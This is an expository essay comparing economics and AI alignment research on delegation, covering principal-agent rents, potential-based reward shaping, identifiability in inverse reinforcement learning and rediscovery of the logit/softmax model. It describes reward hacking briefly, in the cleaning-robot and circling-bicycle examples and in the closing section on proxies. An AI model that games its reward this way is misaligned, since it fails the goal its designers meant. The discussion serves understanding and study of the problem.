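# Parallel rediscovery and citation isolation between economics and alignment research

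## Two fields that study delegation, and what counts as rediscovery

Economics and AI alignment research both study delegation. In the standard economic case, a principal gives a task to an agent who may have other aims, as when an owner hires a manager or a client hires a lawyer. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, so the agent is software and the principal is whoever builds or uses it. Researchers in both fields, as well as control theorists (engineers who study how to steer machines and processes), have worked on incentives, commitment and inferring goals from behaviour, often without reading one another's work.

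Rediscovery here means reaching a result without knowing of, or without using, an earlier equivalent. Citation isolation means that two groups working on related problems cite each other much less than the overlap of their subjects would suggest. Either can occur without the other. Two fields may ignore each other for decades and never reach the same result, and people in a single field rediscover their colleagues' results fairly often.

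### The owner and the manager

Since the 1970s, economists have developed principal-agent theory around the fact that agents usually know or do things that principals cannot see. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists three forms of this problem. Hidden action, or moral hazard, occurs when the principal cannot observe what the agent does after the agreement. Hidden information, or adverse selection, occurs when the agent knows something about itself before the agreement that the principal does not. Non-verifiability occurs when no court or regulator can confirm what happened, even though both parties may have seen it. A contract fixes the agent's pay according to agreed facts, so it cannot depend on facts that are unverifiable.

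A small example shows what hidden action costs. An owner hires a manager for one project, which brings the owner 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager works hard and 0.4 otherwise. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of 10. The manager has no better offer, cares only about average pay minus the cost of effort, and has no savings, so the owner cannot impose a fine.

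An owner who could watch the work would pay 10 for it and keep 80 − 10 = 70 on average. This owner sees only the result, and so has to offer a bonus *b* for success. Hard work is worth the manager's while only if

$$0.8b - 10 \ge 0.4b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b \ge 25.$$

The average bonus is then 0.8 × 25 = 20, so the manager is 10 better off than if they had refused the job. That 10 is an agency rent: what an agent earns above the least it would have accepted, because the principal cannot see everything. The owner keeps 60, which is still more than the 40 an idle, unpaid manager would bring in.

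The rent depends on the assumption that the manager has no savings. If the manager has some, the owner can pay 15 for success and charge 10 for failure. Working and idling then both leave the manager with zero on average, so the manager is just willing to work. The rent disappears and the owner gets the full 70, even though the owner can see no more than before.

Hidden information also produces a rent. Suppose the owner can watch the work, but hard work costs some managers 10 and others 20, and only the managers know their own costs. An owner who wants to be sure of hiring has to offer 20, so a manager whose cost is 10 keeps the extra 10. Economists call the general version of the owner's problem mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome.

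### Reward and policy

Alignment researchers usually start from a different piece of mathematics, the Markov decision process, which is a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, a reward *R* for each move, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the chance of each action, in every state. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected discounted total of rewards as large as possible:

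$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here *s* and *a* are the state and the action at step *t*. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

For a cleaning robot, the state might be the positions of the robot and every patch of dirt, and the reward might be 1 for each patch it picks up. This reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants, and a policy that repeatedly tips the dirt out and collects it again may well score higher than one that leaves the floor clean. Designers write some rewards by hand, like this one, and learn others from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and researchers fit a reward function to the comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it.

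*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) treats an AI agent as analogous to the agent in economics, which maximizes its utility (a number representing how much it wants an outcome), except that designers can program the AI's "utility" or have a machine learn it. LaCroix puts more weight on this difference. A human agent already has values, whereas software has no objective until somebody supplies one, and on LaCroix's account the conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

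A second difference is that the owner pays the manager's bonus, which is why there is a rent to measure. A reward in a training program is only a number, and the designer can double it without spending anything. Training also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will pursue the reward in situations unlike those it met in training, and the owner's calculation has no obvious place for that risk. So a theorem about rents does not carry over to AI just because both fields use the word "agent".

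LaCroix also argues that in economics conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. They are not sufficient, because an owner who sees everything can write a contract that brings the manager into line. In the example above, though, they are necessary, because a manager who did not mind the effort would have no reason to idle, and the hidden action would do no harm. They are not necessary when the manager is the one who lacks information, since a willing manager who does not know what the owner wants can still do the wrong thing. Many alignment problems look more like this than like shirking.

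### Who does alignment research

Alignment research comes from machine-learning researchers at universities, safety teams inside AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people who post on LessWrong, an online forum, and its offshoot the Alignment Forum. Machine-learning researchers write short conference papers with formal reference lists, companies often publish reports on their own websites, and forum writers mostly link to other posts. Economists circulate working papers for years before a journal publishes them. The usual citation databases cover journals and large conferences far better than forums, which affects any measured citation rate.

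The border between the two fields is also somewhat blurred. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen belong to EconCS, a community that combines economics with computer science. Its members work in universities and industry research centres, and have spent years designing online advertising auctions and similar markets.

### Multiples and missed connections

Historians and sociologists of science have long known that people make the same discovery more than once. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton called such cases multiples. Some are simultaneous, and in others a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery that someone else made years before. The observation is itself a multiple. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, notes that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases by 1922, and that writers of many kinds had been pointing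 out the pattern for at least a century and a half, mostly without developing it further.

Merton (1961) proposed in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once is what needs explaining. One piece of support, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats, is the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. The hypothesis is hard to test because a defender can always say that someone else would have made the same discovery if the first had not been published. Merton conceded part of the difficulty two years later, noting that histories record the people who solved a problem and seldom those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely.

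For economics and alignment research, the more useful part of Merton's account concerns what happens after publication. A published discovery can go unnoticed in the mass of scientific information, and somebody then has to report it again before it becomes part of science. A second discovery improves the chance that others will hear of the result. It also helps to confirm the result, though people have independently made the same errors too. Rediscovery is therefore not pure waste on hard problems, but Merton allowed that it may be wasteful on routine ones, where anybody who tries will succeed.

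Merton and a colleague, Elinor Barber, also examined 264 multiples closely. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 per cent had led to a strenuous fight over who came first. The share fell to 72 per cent in the eighteenth century, 59 per cent in the later nineteenth and 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton tentatively suggested that scientists had come to expect duplication as their numbers grew. Fewer multiples now come to light through a dispute, so researchers have to search for the rest.

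In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, coined the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for knowledge that is already in print but that nobody has, because its parts lie in separate literatures. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone. The interesting pairs are also isolated, meaning that their articles do not cite each other and no third article cites both.

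Swanson's best-known case linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. According to *EpiphaNet*, he began with articles on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had thicker blood and stiffer red cells than normal. He then searched for articles about those blood factors without Raynaud's in the title, and found that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Fish oil might therefore help Raynaud's patients, a conclusion that no article had drawn. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* reports that medical experiments verified it two years later. Swanson found a similar link between magnesium and migraine. Bekhuis (2006) points out in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that such a link is only a hypothesis until somebody runs a trial.

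Merton's cases and Swanson's call for different remedies. In a multiple, two groups hold the same result, and they mainly waste the effort of finding it twice. In Swanson's cases, each group holds half of an argument, and nobody has drawn the conclusion. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* includes hidden refutations among the forms of undiscovered public knowledge, as when one literature contains evidence against a hypothesis that researchers in another still entertain. Swanson's idea had an uneven reception. Bekhuis notes that two biologists argued in *Nature* for mining the literature as a complement to experiment, in terms close to Swanson's, without mentioning him.

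### Four verdicts

Merton's definition of multiple discovery requires only that the discoveries be similar, which is too loose a standard for comparing mathematical results. Three questions determine which of four verdicts applies to a case involving economics and alignment research.

| Verdict | Do the assumptions match? | Do the conclusions follow from one another? | Did the later author cite or know the earlier work? |
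|---|---|---|---|
| The same theorem, proved again | Yes, after a change of notation | Yes, in both directions | No sign of it |
| The same model under another name | Yes | Not always: the authors may have proved different things about it | No sign of it |
| A similar idea with different assumptions, hence a different result | No, and the proof depends on the difference | No | Either |
| A credited borrowing | Usually, at least at the start | Often the later result applies or extends the earlier one | Yes, and says so |

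Sometimes only one of the two theorems implies the other. If the earlier theorem implies the later one, the later author has rediscovered a special case. If the later theorem implies the earlier one, the later theorem is a generalisation, and to that extent new.

Scholars have long complained of others renaming their ideas. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, one of Merton's examples, accused Vilfredo Pareto of taking his theory of the "political class" and relabelling it the theory of the "elite". Mosca said that the concept matters in the social sciences, not its form, so a shrewd writer can reproduce somebody else's concept by changing the words. Such a charge is easier to check when the theories are mathematical. Two models are the same if replacing each term of one with a term of the other leaves every assumption intact.

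Differing assumptions are harder to spot because the stories can be nearly identical. If an analyst kept the story of the owner and the manager but let the owner collect fines, there would be no agency rent. That result would be correct for a different model, so it would be a mistake to count it as a rediscovery or a refutation of the original. Credited borrowing is the easiest case to identify. For example, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield use the economics of incomplete contracts to analyse AI alignment.

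The question about knowledge is the weakest of the three, since an absent citation does not prove ignorance. People may have read the earlier work and forgotten it. W. Allen Wallis, a statistician, co-wrote a 1956 textbook that numbered its tables by the page on which they appeared, which he thought was new. An economist wrote to tell him that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis was virtually certain that he had the handbook in his office. He could not remember opening it, but he thought it quite possible that he had looked, forgotten, and then thought of the idea again. Merton calls this cryptomnesia, and it can happen even with a scientist's own work. The physiologist Otto Loewi thought of the basic idea behind his most famous discovery one night, then learned from a former student that he had published it eighteen years before that night.

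Authors also leave out references they remember, perhaps because a result seems too familiar to need one, they learned it in a lecture, or they ran out of pages. Some may do it to hide where an idea came from. J. L. Moreno, who claimed to have originated group psychotherapy, accused students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin of taking his ideas and then "quoting only each other". Merton reports the accusation without judging it, and nobody could judge it from the reference lists alone. An author who took an earlier theorem or model unchanged and hid the source well would be mistaken for a rediscoverer.

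Citation records are still the natural place to begin. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls that one stated goal of the Science Citation Index, the database he founded, was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. He often found duplicates through bibliographic coupling, looking for papers that cite the same earlier works. This method is poorly suited to fields in citation isolation because their papers share few references. For these fields, evidence of duplication has to come from the papers' assumptions and proofs, supplemented by anything the authors have said about what they had read.

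## Reward shaping and inferring goals from behaviour

Economists and computer scientists both know a way to change an agent's rewards without changing its behaviour. Computer scientists use it to make software learn faster. For econometricians, the economists who fit statistical models to data, it is a problem because it means that quite different goals can produce the same behaviour. The two groups also arrived at the same equation for how often an agent will take each action. Both results are theorems about Markov decision processes, so we can check how closely the assumptions and proofs agree.

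### A change of reward that leaves behaviour alone

Economists usually write the discount factor as β instead of γ. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the average reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *h* be any function that assigns a number to each state. Shaping replaces the reward with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s),$$

where *s*′ is the next state and 𝔼 averages over the states that could come next. Computer scientists call *h* a potential, and the procedure potential-based reward shaping.

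To see why the best policy stays the same, follow an agent through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The extra rewards it collects, once discounted, add up to

$$\big(\beta h(s_1) - h(s_0)\big) + \beta\big(\beta h(s_2) - h(s_1)\big) + \beta^2\big(\beta h(s_3) - h(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

The β*h*(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels against the next bracket, and so on along the sum, so after *T* steps only β^*T* *h*(*s*_*T*) − *h*(*s*₀) remains. With β below 1 and a finite number of states, the first term goes to zero as *T* grows, and the total is −*h*(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

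Suppose β = 0.9 and there are two states, A and B. In A, the agent can "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and takes it to B. B gives a reward of 2 at every step for ever. Staying in A for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. B is worth 20 on arrival, so going is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and is the better choice.

If *h*(A) = 0 and *h*(B) = 10, the reward for staying is still 1. The reward for going rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward in B falls to 2 + 9 − 10 = 1. B is now worth only 10, but going is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, as before. The agent behaves the same way, but anyone who saw only the new rewards would conclude that it likes moving from A to B and doesn't care which state it is in.

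The trouble starts when the environment changes. Suppose that "go" now succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in A.

| Policy in A | Value under the true rewards | Value under the shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, when "go" always works | 10 | 10 |
| Go, when "go" always works | 18 | 18 |
| Stay, when "go" works one time in ten | 10 | 10 |
| Keep trying to go, when it works one time in ten | 9.5 | 52.1 |

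The agent should now stay under the true rewards, but if the shaped rewards are carried over unchanged, it should keep trying to go, because each attempt earns 9 whether or not it succeeds. A reward of 9 is correct only if the journey always succeeds. For the new odds, the formula gives 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 0.9, which leads the agent to stay. A designer can avoid the mistake by giving the extra reward after each move, based on the state the agent actually reached, with 9 for a success and 0 for a failure.

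### Shaping as a training aid

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) used the move-by-move version of the formula for a practical purpose in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A learning program can take a very long time to stumble on a distant goal, so programmers add rewards for progress, but these often go wrong. In lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who had trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

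Klassen's simplified version has no discounting. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough will earn more than 100. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back subtracts 3. The loop then earns −2, the same as it would without shaping.

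Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential-based rewards are the only additions that are safe in every Markov decision process. The one exception, already allowed by utility theory, is multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant. Any other addition may make a worse policy look best, and the designer cannot rule this out without knowing more about the process.

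The formula leaves the choice of *h* open. Klassen points out that if *h* is the value of each state under the best policy, then every state in the shaped problem has a value of zero, which makes learning easy. In the two-state example, those values are 18 for A and 20 for B. Using them as the potential makes the reward −0.8 for staying in A, 0 for going to B, and 0 in B. The agent can then choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

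Designers don't know these values before solving the problem, so they have to guess. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a square grid with the goal in the opposite corner from the start, where each step carried a penalty of 1 and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8. They estimated a state's value as minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, and compared learning with this estimate as the potential, with half of it, and with no potential. In another experiment, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential was an estimate of the time it still needed. Klassen concludes that thinking in terms of potentials helps designers find shaping rewards that are useful in practice.

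### The same freedom as a limit on evidence

Econometricians encounter the formula when they infer people's preferences from a sequence of observed choices, a problem they call dynamic discrete choice. A reward function is identified if an unlimited amount of data could, in principle, single it out. Shaping shows that these data cannot do so. The rewards 1, 0 and 2 in the example produce the same choices as 1, 9 and 1, so more observations of the same kind would not distinguish them.

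An engineer who only wants a machine to copy a skilled driver may not need to know the driver's goals. Economists usually do need to know people's goals, because they want to predict what people will do after something changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Economists instead estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated their choices under other tax rates.

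In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this concern to a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People choose their decision rules to suit their circumstances, so a rule that fits today's behaviour may fail once a new policy changes those circumstances. An economist who had settled on the rewards 1, 9 and 1 would wrongly predict that people would keep trying to reach B after the journey had become nearly hopeless.

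Non-identification was in print in economics by 1994, at least five years before Ng and colleagues published. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) write that little is known about the identification of these models "except that they are generically not identified". Their paper came three years after Ng's, but they credit the result to Rust's 1994 chapter in the *Handbook of Econometrics*, *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*. Abbring and Daljord (2016), in *Identifying the Discount Factor*, cite Lemma 3.3 of that chapter alongside Proposition 2 of Magnac and Thesmar. Rawat and Rust trace the non-identification result to a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller.

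It is harder to say who first wrote down the whole family of equivalent rewards. Rawat and Rust credit the finding that behaviour does not uniquely determine rewards to Hotz and Miller, Rust, Ng and colleagues, and Magnac and Thesmar, without separating what each proved. They take the name "potential-based reward shaping" from Ng.

### From Kalman to inverse reinforcement learning

The oldest version of the inference problem comes from control theory, where engineers call it inverse optimal control. According to Cao and colleagues, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function it minimises.

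A simple example shows how much of a controller's goal can be inferred from its behaviour. A controller moves a machine towards a target at distance *x* with speed *u*, minimising the total over time of *qx*² + *u*². The best rule is to move at a speed of √*q* times the distance. An observer who sees the machine always moving at three times its distance from the target can infer that *q* = 9. If the weight on effort is also unknown, the observer learns only the ratio of the two weights, since weights of 18 and 2 produce the same motion as 9 and 1. Even this inference requires assuming that the cost is quadratic. Cao and colleagues report Kalman's observation that, without such an assumption, an observer can conclude only that the controller's actions were the best for whatever it was pursuing.

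Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa studied how to rank outcomes when an action takes effect immediately. In 1978 Thomas Sargent studied a dynamic version, which Cao and colleagues describe as finding the proper wage by observing how the demand for labour changed over time.

Most later econometricians built on John Rust's 1987 model of how one man, Harold Zurcher, decided when to replace bus engines. A standard Markov decision process predicts that two buses in the same recorded condition will always get the same treatment, so a single exception would refute the model. Rust therefore assumed that the decision-maker notices things the researcher does not, such as an odd noise from an engine. His deliberate choices then look random to the researcher. Daniel McFadden had used the same idea for one-off choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences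 of choices.

Fitting the model requires two nested loops. The outer loop tries values for the unknown rewards, and for each trial the inner loop solves the whole decision problem and checks how well the solution fits the observed choices. Hotz and Miller later found a method that needs less computation. It first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data, then fits the rewards without solving the decision problem again for each trial.

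Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning version of the problem, in 1998. Two years later, Ng and Russell gave two reasons to want it. Reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how people and animals learn, and a reward function inferred from an expert could be used to build a machine that behaves well. They assumed that the expert always takes the best action and that rewards depend only on the state. Under these assumptions, many reward functions fit the expert's behaviour, including a constant one, which makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell chose the reward function that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives.

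Real experts are inconsistent, and no list of features includes everything they care about, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues used a probabilistic model. In 2008 they modelled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths held back for testing.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends Kalman's question to systems that are neither linear nor quadratic, so it does not repeat his answer. Engineers studying human walking and arm movements in 2010 and 2011 also used nested loops, which Rawat and Rust compare to Rust's. By 2016, machine-learning researchers had merged the two lines of work, inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning.

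### Two derivations of one choice rule

Rust and Ziebart both needed a formula for the probability of each action. Let *Q*(*a*) be the average value of action *a*, counting its immediate reward and everything that follows.

Rust's derivation starts from taste shocks, which are private bonuses or penalties ε(*a*) that the agent sees for each action before choosing. The agent takes the action with the highest *Q*(*a*) + ε(*a*). The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, in which ε falls below *x* with probability exp(−*ce*^−*x*). Setting the constant *c* to about 0.56 makes the average shock zero. If *m*_*a* stands for *ce*^*Q*(*a*), and *M* for the sum of *m*_*a* over all actions, then the total worth of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) + ε(*a*), falls below *x* with probability exp(−*m*_*a* *e*^−*x*).

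Action *a* wins if its total comes out at some *x* and every other total falls below that *x*. Multiplying the density of the one by the probability of the other gives *m*_*a* *e*^−*x* exp(−*Me*^−*x*). Substituting *u* = *e*^−*x* and adding up over all values of *x* gives

$$P(a) = \int_0^\infty m_a e^{-Mu}\,du = \frac{m_a}{M} = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}.$$

Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and computer scientists call it softmax.

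The other derivation has no hidden shocks. The agent instead gets a bonus for being unpredictable, and picks its probabilities π(*a*) to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

The second part, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the choice. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, and largest when all actions are equally likely. At the best set of probabilities, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This requires *Q*(*a*) − log π(*a*) to be the same for every action. Call that common value *V*. Then π(*a*) = *e*^(*Q*(*a*) − *V*), and because the probabilities add up to one,

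$$V = \log \sum_b e^{Q(b)}, \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}.$$

It remains to check the future, which is part of *Q*. In the entropy model, being in state *s* is worth *V*(*s*), the logarithm just given. In the shock model it is worth the average of the highest total. All the totals fall below *x* with probability exp(−*Me*^−*x*), which is another Gumbel distribution, and its average is the same logarithm. So both models satisfy

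$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

With β below 1 these equations have exactly one solution, so the two agents behave identically in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, given the same rewards and discount factor, the two agents produce the same probabilities for everything an observer could record. If the shocks are more widely spread, the entropy bonus needs a proportionally larger weight.

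The models match because the agent takes an unattractive action only when that action's shock is unusually large. If it takes an action one time in ten, the average shock when it does so is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Averaging over all the actions the agent takes gives exactly the entropy, so the bonus in one model equals the average shock the agent receives in the other.

The models still differ in whether they attribute apparently random behaviour to shocks the researcher can't see or to a taste for unpredictability. Rawat and Rust see no obvious reason why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour, though they mention work that derives the same formula, for a single choice, from the cost of acquiring information. In principle, a researcher could test the two explanations by recording the shocks. If the shocks are real, the apparent randomness would disappear, whereas an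 agent with a taste for unpredictability would still behave randomly.

The match also depends on whether *Q* accounts for future shocks. In 2007, three years before the version that matches Rust's, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used a similar softmax formula for inverse reinforcement learning, but they calculated *Q* for an agent that will never face shocks. In the two-state example, with "go" reliable again, that agent values going at 18 and staying once more at 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so it goes 69 per cent of the time. Rust's agent expects to benefit from later shocks while it waits in A, which raises the value of staying to 17.7, so it goes only 57 per cent of the time.

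Ziebart's 2008 model has a different limitation. It maximises the entropy of whole paths, including randomness that comes from the environment, which makes the agent appear to like risk. It matches the econometric model only when the outcome of each action is certain. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues counted only the randomness in the agent's own choices, and Rawat and Rust call the resulting model "nearly isomorphic" to the econometric one.

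The fitting procedures are also equivalent. Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted sum of distance and time. Ziebart's method adjusts the weights until the model's average distance and time match the driver's. An econometrician would choose the weights that make the observed choices most probable, and those weights produce the same match. By the standards set out earlier, this is one model, and it has had two names since 2010. Ziebart took the entropy principle from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recommended choosing the probabilities that assume least beyond the data. This source in physics makes it more plausible that Ziebart did not get the model from economics.

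### How much the choices leave open

The softmax formula also shows exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart. Taking logarithms and substituting for *Q* gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the shaping formula with *V* as the potential. An observer could therefore reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly by setting each reward equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes that action. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It is also the counterpart, for a noisy agent, of the ideal training reward in Klassen's slides. This reward already includes what the agent expects to come later, so a learner trained on it doesn't need to look ahead, but an observer can't use it to separate what the agent likes from what the agent expects.

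Cao and colleagues proved the full result in 2021. Replacing *V* in the equation above with any function of the state and solving for *r* gives a reward that produces the observed choices, and every reward that produces them can be obtained this way. The researchers explain the size of the gap by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers, but the data supply only 30 because the choice probabilities in each state add up to one. The missing 10 are the values of the potential, one for each state. This count assumes that the spread of the shocks is known; otherwise the units of reward are unknown as well.

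Econometricians usually choose among equivalent rewards by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, for instance that leaving a market yields zero reward. *Identification of discrete choice dynamic programming models with nonparametric distribution of unobservables* credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that some such assumption is necessary even if the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks. The assumption is risky because a wrong value fits the observed choices as well as the right one, and its predictions fail only when circumstances change. But Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions are the same whichever of the equivalent rewards is true.

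Another way to fill the gap is to watch the agent in a second environment. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The two-state example satisfies their condition. When going always works, an agent with the true rewards goes 57 per cent of the time, and so does one with the shaped rewards. When going works one time in ten, the first agent goes 37 per cent of the time and the second more than 98 per cent. The equations for both environments together have only one solution, in which the reward is 1 lower for going than for staying and 1 higher for B than for the other state.

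Machine-learning researchers have met the problem in practice. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A reward learned by an earlier method was useless for the changed body. Fu's method included a separate shaping term, meant to absorb whatever depended on the old environment, and the ant learned to crawl using the remaining reward. The method is guaranteed to work only if actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward depends on the state alone. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely meet these conditions.

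In both fields, a telescoping sum proves that adding a potential term leaves behaviour unchanged, but the converses are different theorems. Ng and colleagues asked which additions are safe in every possible environment. The econometric question is which rewards fit the choices seen in one environment, and for an agent that always takes the best action, many more rewards fit than potential terms can produce. For example, if the reward at B were 3 instead of 2, going would still be best, yet no potential produces that change. The potential family is the complete answer to the econometric question only when the agent's choices are noisy, so that their exact frequencies carry information.

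So Ng's converse was new, and it does not follow from non-identification. Judging by date and content, the half that the fields share looks like a rediscovery. Whether it was strictly a rediscovery depends on what Ng, Harada and Russell had read by 1999. Their abstract mentions utility theory, so they knew of at least some economics.

### Independent origins, and a rediscovery in 2024

Rawat and Rust write that the fields had "independent origins" and later converged, with dynamic discrete choice arising in the 1980s and inverse reinforcement learning over a decade later. Rust has a stake in this history because he built one of the models, but the account is not especially self-serving, since he could have accused the later field of copying. They present no evidence about what Russell, Ng or Ziebart had read. "Independent" is therefore best read as meaning that the later methods did not grow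 out of the earlier ones, which the different derivations support. Some machine learning researchers may still have heard of the econometric work. Kang, who works at a business school and writes for both audiences, similarly describes two communities working on one model under different names. Some researchers have since built estimators that combine the two traditions.

The best-documented rediscovery is *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues wanted to predict where cars would go next in Fortaleza, Brazil, using data from 272 roadside sensors that read number plates. They objected that inverse reinforcement learning treats drivers as if they chose at random. They argued that drivers choose deliberately and only look random because the observer cannot see everything they see. So they added a part hidden from the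 observer to the state, gave it a Gumbel distribution, and derived the softmax rule.

This is Rust's 1987 argument, and each assumption matches his. The hidden term is added to the reward, is drawn afresh at each step, and has the same distribution as in his model. The main restriction is that drivers always reach the location they choose. The journal version appeared in 2024, and Rawat and Rust remark in a footnote that it derives the softmax policy independently, "rediscovering the DDC [dynamic discrete choice] approach".

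The 2021 preprint's 37 references include McFadden on probabilistic choice and a standard textbook on discrete choice by Kenneth Train, but nothing by Rust or by Hotz and Miller. Its authors came close to the earlier work, having read economists on single choices, but they worked out the sequential case for themselves. Their wording supports this, because the first contribution they list is proposing and formalising "a new approach", and they would have had little reason to call it that if they had known Rust's model.

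Although their model was old, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues contributed a new application and a proof that Ziebart's 2008 model is a special case of theirs. They applied the method to 48,920 trips. With just two features, distance and travel time, it predicted the next sensor correctly 65 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent when they also used the usual destinations from each starting point. Guessing the sensor with the shortest travel time was correct 59 per cent of the time. A table of observed frequencies for every pair of sensors was correct 74 per cent of the time, but it has more than 70,000 entries to fill.

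Other authors did cite work from the other field. Cao and colleagues, whose affiliations are all in mathematics or at the Alan Turing Institute in London, cite Kalman, Sargent and Lucas, and say that Magnac and Thesmar "give a similar result to ours" with a different source of randomness. Their characterisation of the reward therefore extends earlier work that they credit. They also report that after they released a preprint, Kuno Kim and colleagues, working in machine learning, published a closely related analysis for environments without randomness.

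*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits Ng and colleagues with the original invariance result and extends it to all changes of reward that preserve the best policies. It also works out, for several kinds of data about what people want, which changes of reward can never be detected from that data. It cites Cao and colleagues on how observing several tasks reduces the ambiguity, and their paper cites Magnac and Thesmar in a remark after its first theorem.

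## Rewarding a proxy: incentive theory and reward hacking

The designer of an agent's rewards knows exactly what they are, even when an observer can't tell, but those rewards are usually a proxy for something harder to measure. Economists and management scholars have studied this problem since the 1970s in the context of pay. Alignment researchers study it as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy while failing at what the designer meant it to measure. Both groups have proved theorems about the harm a bad proxy can do, including one in each field that depends on the angle between the proxy and the goal.

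### Paying for one thing and wanting another

Steven Kerr named the problem in the title of a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it for agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. According to the summary in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), the best bonus for a measurable task depends on how it affects effort on the tasks the principal can't measure, so the principal may do better with a weaker bonus than the measure would allow. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better.

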